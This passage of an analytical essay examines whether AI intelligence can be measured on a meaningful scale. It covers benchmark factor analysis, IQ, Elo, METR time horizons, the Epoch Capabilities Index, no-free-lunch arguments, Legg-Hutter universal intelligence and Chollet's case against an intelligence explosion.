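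Four models are far too few to support the last step. When Krakauer scrambled the scores of the eight models in the first period to remove any real correlations, the first component still reached 61 per cent about one time in 20. With only four models, chance would produce large shares even more often, so 64 per cent is compatible with a strong general factor or with none. Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor. He puts more weight on the fall from 92 to 77 per cent between the first two periods, which uses all five benchmarks but compares just seven models with seven others. Some of the decline could also come from benchmarks on which the best models scored close to the maximum, since small differences there are mostly noise.

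A different problem with the 90 per cent figure is that later models are better at everything. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at both arithmetic and programming, and this alone makes scores on the two correlate, even if developers' work on one never helped with the other. Spearman had a similar problem with children's ages. In one group at the village school, intelligence and the ability to tell tones apart correlated at −0.25, but the figure became +0.41 once he had corrected for age and measurement error. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the average correlation among the five was 0.71 and the first component's share fell to 77 per cent, which matches the formula for equal correlations. So most of the factor isn't a side effect of steady progress, at least in this small sample.

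Newer analyses also find a dominant factor, but they disagree about its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and attributes this partly to the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half of the variance. The *ADELE technical blog* cites an earlier study that found three factors, and attributes such conflicts to tests and models that are not diverse enough. The share depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included, so a drop from 90 per cent in one study to 50 in another doesn't mean that AI became less general.

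Epoch AI also found a second component, though it was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. An Epoch researcher couldn't decide what to call this component until a colleague recognised the pattern as that of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

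Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

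Whether the general factor is deep or contingent matters more for an intelligence explosion than how large it is. If it is deep, a machine that improved itself at programming would also get better at law and biology without extra work. If it is contingent, the machine would have to work on each skill separately, though it might still get through a long list if each took little effort. Factor analysis can't settle the question, but experiments could, because developers can train a model on one skill and measure how the others change. Nobody can do this as cleanly with people.

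### Outside the tested range

Even if g had a single cause, it would describe only how members of the tested group differ from one another. It would leave out anything they all share, because that doesn't vary among them. Nearly all adults can use language, so that ability contributes almost nothing to the differences between them, though it is a large part of what separates people from chimpanzees. A factor derived from human scores could therefore miss whatever would make a mind far more capable than any human.

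The positive manifold also doesn't show how far the scores could go. In a slightly modified version of Thomson's model, each person has a 50% chance of having each element, and a test score counts how many of the elements sampled by the test the person has. The tests still correlate at about 0.5 however many elements there are, but a mind with all N elements would be √N standard deviations above the average. With 24 elements, that is 4.9 standard deviations. About one person in 17 million would have the full set, or several hundred people alive today, and nobody could ever surpass them. With 10,000 elements, the ceiling would be 100 standard deviations above the average, and no human would ever have come near it. The positive manifold would look the same in both cases, so it can't support either the claim that intelligence extends far above the human range or the claim that it stops at the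 top of that range.

A standard deviation only measures distance within the tested group. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index is useful for ranking models, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of its steps depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ points.

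### A definition of AGI taken from human tests

The most prominent attempt to apply human psychometrics to AI relies less on g than one might expect. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy based on a century of factor analysis, with g at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those. The paper adapts human tests for ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent.

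Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the list of abilities and the style of the tests, but not the general factor. Their total is a weighted sum, and they say weights other than the ones they chose would also be reasonable. Both models they tested scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A factor analysis would not have revealed this, because the models didn't differ on it, but a checklist based on human abilities does.

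An average can still hide such a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area at once. Multiplying the ten scores, for example, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero.

Human tests may not measure the same thing in a machine as they do in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that standardising a test on people makes the procedure repeatable, but doesn't establish that a given score means the same for an AI. A person who can recite a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general. A language model can do it because the whole list is still in its input, so its success may tell us little about how it would handle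 a film.

The scale also stops at 100 per cent, so a system that far surpassed people in all ten areas would get the same score as one that only just matched them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are defining human-level AI, based on what well-educated individuals can do and not on everyone's best abilities combined. For superintelligence, they use Bostrom's definition instead of the scale.

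## Is there a scale on which a machine could be a thousand times smarter?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often contain multipliers. Loosemore and Goertzel require a machine a hundred to a thousand times above the human level, and Chalmers argues from improvements of 10 per cent per generation. These figures make sense only on a scale with a true zero, which IQ lacks.

### What IQ points can express

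An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. An *interval* scale also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, as length and duration do, so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

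IQ is basically ordinal. Testers rank people by raw score, then assign numbers so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means someone did better than about 98 per cent of people. The highest scorer among 8 billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve only one person in 10^784 would rank that high. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so nobody could get that score by being ranked against other people.

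The phrase "10 per cent more intelligent" has a similar problem. An IQ of 110 is 10 per cent higher than an IQ of 100 only because psychologists chose 100 as the average. If they had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 567 and 500, a difference of 13 per cent. With an average of zero, the percentage would be undefined. Lewis (2026) adds in *General capability* that the equal spacing of IQ points is also a convention, since the gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 only because scores are fitted to a bell curve.

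Claims about growth in intelligence depend on the kind of scale used to measure it. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, in which going from 1 to 2 counts as the same increase as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, in which it counts as the same increase as going from 2 to 3. Measuring relative growth requires a ratio scale, and measuring absolute growth requires at least an interval scale. If we can only rank levels of intelligence, the sequences 1, 2, 4 and 1, 2, 3 are equivalent, because each shows only that intelligence increased twice.

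### One chess record, three growth curves

Chess players have an agreed measure of strength, the Elo rating. The difference d between two players' ratings predicts their results, with a draw counting as half a win:

odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year. Suppose that a program starts 400 points behind a champion whose strength never changes, and improves at that speed:

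| Years | Rating compared with the champion | Odds against the champion | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 10.6 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 21.3 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 31.9 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, while the odds grow exponentially, doubling every 3.2 years. The share of points follows an S-shaped curve, and by the last row progress seems to have almost stopped. The same game results can therefore be described as explosive progress or as stagnation, depending on which measure is used.

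The odds of winning do have a true zero, since a player can lose every time. In July 2021 the best program, Stockfish, was rated 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, the highest rating any human has reached. That implies odds of about 46 to 1 in its favor, but it is less clear that Stockfish was 46 times better at chess. Lewis notes that the best engines beat people so reliably mainly because they never make a clear mistake, and he doubts that avoiding mistakes should count for nearly everything.

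The odds also depend on the length of the contest. If one player beats another in two games out of three, with no draws, the odds are 2 to 1. In a best-of-three match between the same two players, the odds are about 2.9 to 1. If odds measured how much better one player is, the stronger player would have gone from twice as good to almost three times as good without either player improving.

### Does intelligence grow more slowly than computing power?

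One of Thorstad's objections to the intelligence explosion relies on the same study. He argues that intelligence grows sublinearly in quantities such as processing speed, meaning that multiplying the speed by ten multiplies intelligence by less than ten. Thompson and colleagues measured what a tenfold increase in computing power brought in several fields:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
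|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point score for matching the real molecule |
| Weather, three days ahead | A third of a degree |

In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. Chess shows how this can happen. If each player had ten possible moves, looking one move further ahead would multiply the number of positions to evaluate by ten. A program looking four moves ahead would have to evaluate 10,000 positions, and one looking six moves ahead would have to evaluate a million.

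Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in computing brings linear gains at best. But if we measure chess performance by the odds of winning, each tenfold increase in computing, which adds 242 Elo points, multiplies the odds by about four. On that measure, performance also grows exponentially, though more slowly than computing.

That version is still sublinear, because ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of winning a game by only four. But chess strength has grown faster than computing power if we measure it by the odds of winning a best-of-three match. If a program's odds of winning a game are 100 to 1, ten times the computing power raises them to 400 to 1. Assuming no games are drawn, its odds of winning the match then rise from about 3,400 to 1 to about 54,000 to 1, almost a sixteenfold increase.

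Some of the other measures could never have grown exponentially for long. A score out of 100 that rises 6.7 points per step must stop rising within 15 steps, however capable the systems become, and the error in a weather forecast can't fall below zero.

Thorstad's other example is the number of transistors in the best circuits, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He expects readers to find it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over those 50 years. The claim does sound absurd, but saying that the true multiple is smaller also assumes that intelligence has a ratio scale. Without one, "33 million times" is neither right nor too high. The same increase is 25 doublings, so someone who prefers logarithms could say that computers gained 25 units.

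He partly anticipates this by asking anyone who makes such a claim to say what kind of intelligence has grown that much, and why more of it should bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design machines. If his argument is read as a demand for that explanation, it holds whatever scale is used. An advocate can always find a scale on which progress is exponential, but then has to show that it measures something an intelligence explosion depends on.

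One version of his argument doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. To beat its predecessor in about four games out of five by computing power alone, a chess program needs ten times as much of it. Its successor needs ten times as much again. Computing power does have a ratio scale, and it costs money, so a series of machines that improved only by using more hardware would soon become unaffordable.

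Machines can also improve through better software. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue used far more hardware to beat him. In their own analysis, Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, which leaves little for software. But programs gained better software and hardware over the same decades, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

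The claim that there will be an explosion depends on the choice of scale as much as Thorstad's does. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, so "intelligence will grow exponentially" means only "intelligence will grow" until somebody fixes the scale. Bostrom's curve, which becomes infinite in 18 months, depends on the scale a little less, because its logarithm becomes infinite at the same time. But if we measure the same machine by the percentage of problems it can solve, its score can't go above 100.

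### Bits of optimisation power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an agent by how small a target it can hit. He ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Each bit of optimisation power halves that fraction, so a fraction of 1 in 1,024 means the agent has exerted 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10.

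The measure has a true zero, since an agent that ends up with the worst possible outcome scores zero bits. It also applies to anything with preferences, including a machine that nobody could give an IQ test. But the score depends on how we count outcomes. A thief who opens a lock with three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has hit one setting in 1,000, which is about 10 bits. If we count only two equally likely outcomes, open and shut, opening the lock scores 1 bit.

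Bits are also logarithms, so they have the same ambiguity as Elo ratings. Opening a lock with six dials takes about 20 bits, twice as many as opening one with three, but the target is a thousand times smaller. The definition doesn't specify whether the thief who opens the six-dial lock is twice as good as the one who opens the three-dial lock, or a thousand times as good. That thief may also just have had longer to try combinations. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, which he took to be the efficient use of resources to optimise across many different domains. To score an agent across domains, we would need to decide which problems count and how much, as Legg and Hutter tried to do with their measure.

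### METR's time horizon

Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. The research group METR published one in March 2025, called the *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt a set of tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

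ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is zero when p is 50 per cent, so the horizon is the time at which log₂ t equals α/β. If α is 7 and β is 1, the horizon is 2⁷ minutes, or a little over two hours. On a task twice as long, the same agent would succeed about 27 per cent of the time. The horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

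Time horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated that horizons doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and every 130.8 days from 2023 on.

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements. These included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains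 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. We should expect this from a ratio scale, because if every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if the error depended on the task, for example if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder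 tasks.

Time has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one time horizon is twice as long as another. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than 1,400 times as long as GPT-3.5's. But these horizons are measured in human working time on a particular set of tasks, and concluding that Opus 4.6 is 1,400 times as capable would be a further step.

Lewis has a good argument against treating capability as proportional to the time horizon. METR measured horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. A hard university mathematics problem might take a doctoral student an hour and an ordinary adult months of study, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds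 of times more capable. Exponentially longer horizons would then reflect roughly steady growth in the difficulty of the tasks AI can do.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to test how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. They estimated difficulty from which systems succeeded at which tasks, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

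They also estimated each system's ability directly, on a scale where equal gains multiply the odds of success by equal amounts, as in Elo ratings. After they adjusted the scale's zero and unit, these estimates nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. Lewis found a similar relationship using the percentage of tasks completed, which rises by about six points with each doubling of the horizon. The same test results can therefore show either the linear trend Thorstad expects or the exponential trend he asked his opponents for, depending on the scale.

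The horizon also depends on whose work the tasks represent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed real research tasks inside the company without help. In October 2026 they succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. A 50 per cent horizon on this work would be a few hours at most, much shorter than the 12 hours METR measured in February for an older model from another company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. The data fit that conclusion, but they also show rapid progress, with success on the longer tasks more than doubling in seven months.

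### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not try to express ability in hours. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability is 2 units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27 per cent, so the two are 3 units apart. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together. Because benchmarks overlap, it can compare models that never took the same test.

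The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. It is therefore meaningless to say that one model is twice as capable as another on this index. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores equally well but space the models differently.

Claims about acceleration depend on whether a point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the index. Changing the scale's zero or unit would not affect the 1.9, because it is a ratio of two rates on the same scale, but stretching only part of the scale would. If each point gained since October 2025 stood for half as much improvement as an earlier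 point, the models would have improved slightly more slowly since then than before.

Lewis gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, which might explain some of the earlier, apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's figure is still evidence that Anthropic sped up, but the case is stronger when other evidence that doesn't depend on the index supports it.

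### Which claims need which scale

Many claims about superhuman AI need much less than a ratio scale:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A machine is better than every human at every task considered | An order within each task |
| A machine is further above humans than humans are above mice | A way to compare large gaps |
| AI improved twice as fast this year as last year | An interval scale |
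| Each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last | A ratio scale of intelligence |
| A machine does the same work a thousand times faster | A ratio scale of time |

Chalmers's comparison with mice requires less than it seems to, because people can often tell that one gap is larger than another without having a unit for either. For example, the gap in chess strength between a beginner and a grandmaster is clearly larger than the gap between two grandmasters, whichever scale we use. Such comparisons work only when the gaps are very unequal, though, and they don't give a rate of growth.

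"A thousand times smarter" therefore has no settled meaning, but "a thousand times faster", "a thousand times cheaper" and "a thousand copies" do. If an advocate specifies one of these, a critic can ask whether it would produce the predicted results. For instance, a thousand copies of a mediocre chess player would not play as well as a grandmaster.

We can also describe an intelligence explosion without a unit of intelligence, by ranking levels of ability and dating when machines reach each one. We could ask how long it takes to get from a machine that matches an average AI researcher to one that outperforms the best, and from there to one that outperforms everybody in nearly every field. Those dates stay the same however we rescale intelligence. The sceptics' main alternative can be described the same way. A ceiling is a level of ability that no machine ever passes, and diminishing returns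 mean that each milestone takes more computing power or research than the one before.

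## Are there any general-purpose minds?

Kelly also claimed that humans don't have general-purpose minds and that AI systems won't either. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, defended a similar view in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". He wrote that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus. If Chollet is right, human-level general intelligence doesn't exist, so a forecast of machines that go far beyond it has no starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

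### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's shortest argument is that the no-free-lunch theorem shows general intelligence is impossible. According to the theorem, which David Wolpert published in its first form in 1996, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

A tiny case shows why. Suppose there are four possible inputs, A to D, and each has a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A, B and C and has to guess the label of D. If the first three labels are all 0, only two labellings of the four inputs fit what the learner has seen:

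| A | B | C | D | A learner that expects more of the same | A learner that expects a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |

Whatever the first three labels are, two labellings fit them, one with a 0 for D and one with a 1. There are 16 labellings, and every rule for guessing D's label from the other three is right in exactly eight. More data doesn't help, because a learner that has seen 999 of 1,000 labels still faces two equally common possibilities for the last. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a version for any finite number of inputs and labels by the same kind of counting.

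Scientists often choose between learning methods by testing them on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that the theorem implies keeping the worst one would work equally well on average over all problems.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) correctly concludes that nobody can define "general learning" without first choosing a range of tasks. But Chollet needs the stronger conclusion that no mind could be good at most of the tasks that actually come up, and the theorem doesn't provide it. The average over all labellings includes a huge number of worlds in which past observations don't help predict the future. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that if all labellings are equally likely, the data a learner has seen provide no evidence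 about the rest. Somebody who reasoned this way and saw a coin land heads 1,000 times in a row would still think tails was as likely as heads on the next toss.

Chollet's use of the theorem would also rule out humans being more intelligent than octopuses. Averaged over all possible problems, a human does no better than an octopus, and neither does better than random guessing. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, so their advantage over octopuses must come from the problems that the actual world presents. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine having an equally large advantage over humans on those problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the theorem trivial, wrote that Chollet's essay had left him "profoundly annoyed".

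### Why learning works anyway

The usual reply to the theorem is that the actual world is far more structured than most possible worlds. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. A short program can print a million zeros, but for most strings of random digits, no program is much shorter than the string itself. At most about one string in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than it is. Real data sets can be compressed by far more than 20 bits.

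Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether data from different fields have structure in common. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks generalised to new cases, even though the tables had no spatial structure. Researchers used to build separate kinds of program for images and language, but a single design, the transformer, now handles both, which also suggests common structure.

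In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint discuss the exact condition under which all methods of searching for the best solution tie, if every problem in the set is equally likely. The set must include every shuffled version of each of its problems. If the problem is to find the highest point in a landscape, for example, shuffling the heights among the locations would leave no slopes to follow, so walking uphill would be useless. The methods tie only if such landscapes are as common as ordinary hills. Igel and Toussaint report that problems people want to solve in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

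Wolpert doesn't claim that all problems are equally likely, but he warns that critics who show that the real world has structure haven't yet shown which learning method suits it. A learner that does well in many fields must make assumptions that match whatever those fields have in common. Human brains and neural networks seem to do this fairly well, but the evidence is their success so far, not a proof.

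Learners can therefore be more or less general in the actual world. Yudkowsky illustrates this with four ways to predict a sequence of coin tosses:

1. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
2. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about 67 per cent. It can learn any fixed bias from experience.
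3. A human can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads and never notice the pattern.
4. Solomonoff induction considers every pattern that a computer could generate and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. No real computer could run it.

The second predictor does much better than the first on most coins. On the coin that suits the first best, it does almost as well after a couple of hundred tosses. No predictor is best on every possible sequence, but each is more general than the one before it. A machine could be more general than a human in the same way.

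### A universal measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any possible agent, without using human tests. Their informal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

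- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
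- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest description as a program for some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If describing a coin-guessing game takes 10 bits and describing chess takes 30, chess has about a millionth of the guessing game's weight. An agent that played perfect chess and failed at everything else would therefore get almost no credit. Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue and a higher one to a simple program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They suggest that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

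The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

If the measure worked in theory, it would still answer much of what Kelly and Chollet say, since it would put every agent on one scale of general ability. It would give less support to claims that a machine could be a thousand times smarter. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version in which every score lies between 0 and 1, and they mention a natural way to give an agent that acts at random a score of one half. On that scale, nothing could be even twice as intelligent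 as the random agent.

Leike and Hutter's main finding is that an agent's score depends on the reference machine. Using a different machine changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But the measure uses complexity as an exponent, so a 20-bit change multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

They give an extreme example, an environment in which one opening action brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing. They then rig the measure so that this environment carries 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent that happens to choose the right first action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is later. With constructions of this kind, AIXI can score close to zero and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

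Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural, which seems fair. But nobody has found a satisfactory mathematical definition of a natural one, so somebody still has to decide which environments count most in the measure. Notably, Hutter reached this conclusion about a measure he had helped invent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects an earlier step, the appeal to Occam's razor (the principle that simpler explanations are preferable) to justify giving simple environments more weight.

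Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes any departure from it. Saying that a machine is better than people at everything therefore makes sense only for a limited range of tasks. Bostrom limits his definition of superintelligence to "domains of interest".

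### Chollet's other arguments

Most of Chollet's essay doesn't depend on the theorem. He argues that intelligence is tied to its situation, and gives the example of a newly made human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. The brain comes prepared for hands, a mouth and eyes that move with the head, so it might not survive more than a few days.

Yudkowsky accepts that the parts of the brain that control movement may be this specialised, but he thinks people at a control panel could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to drive cars and fly planes. He also objects that needing some experience of a new situation is different from needing a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. This is a good reply to the thought experiment, though how much experience a machine needs will vary from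 task to task.

Chollet next argues that a brain is useless without a culture. He says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence, and that even a gifted person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve proportionally more, which suggests to him that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do.

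Yudkowsky compares the human brain's need for culture to its need for light. The visual parts of the brain don't develop well without light in childhood, because they evolved where light was reliably present. Other people were reliably present too, which explains why human brains need a culture, but a designer could build a mind that needs less from its surroundings. He also says that we can learn little from differences in IQ between people about what other designs could do, because all human brains have nearly the same design and size. Similarly, the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build a rocket would have been a bad reason to conclude that humans couldn't.

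Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It surpassed human players in three days without any of the recorded games or expert teaching that they draw on. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the rest of human thought, but Go differs from much of it in at least one important way. It has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can get more reliable experience by playing more games. A program can't find out whether a drug works this way. Mathematics and programming are more like Go in this respect, because a computer can check a proof or run a piece of code.

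Chollet also argues that no individual AI could design a better AI, because no individual human could design a superhuman AI alone. Billions of people, working over thousands of years and storing what they learned in books and machines, built the civilisation that may one day produce one.

Yudkowsky answers that single machines have already beaten the accumulated efforts of civilisation at chess and Go. He also cites a game in which Garry Kasparov played thousands of people, who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Kasparov won, so a thousand brains working together need not be a thousand times as good as one. The game is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents, and a group can't divide up the choice of a chess move as easily as a research project. But Chollet's conclusion also has a gap, because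 an AI's owners can run thousands of copies of it, so one AI need not be comparable to one person.

Finally, Chollet says that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Better robots help build better robots, and a larger empire can conquer more land. But bottlenecks and opposition slow such systems down, and progress is roughly linear. He thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, even though scientists had better tools.

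Chollet's claim that progress is linear is false as a general rule. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. Personal investing, one of Chollet's own examples, is also a counterexample, since money that earns 5 per cent a year doubles about every 14 years. Chollet's claim is more plausible for science. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracy. He expects a single unified agent to avoid the problem, though this is speculation. Physics also has no agreed unit of progress, so describing its progress as linear is only an impression.

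### The global brain, and what happened instead

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher, had already made a similar case against the philosopher David Chalmers in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He argues that intelligence comes from constant, detailed interaction with the world through senses and movement, so it couldn't arise in a closed system. He expects superhuman intelligence to come from a "Global Brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, and not from one isolated machine improving itself.

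In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his work, Chalmers says that if bodies and culture are crucial, AI can include them. Engineers could put an AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings as well as the brain. He admits that simulating the surroundings might take more computing power, but sees no reason why the rest of his argument would fail.

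Language models have since confirmed part of what Chollet and Heylighen said, because none of them became capable in isolation. Developers trained them on a large share of everything people have written, then gave them search engines, programming tools and other AI agents to work with. But the need for culture has held AI back less than Chollet's argument suggests. A child takes about 20 years to absorb enough of a culture to start doing research, whereas a model can absorb far more text in a single training run and every copy of it starts with the same knowledge, which is close to what Chalmers proposed.

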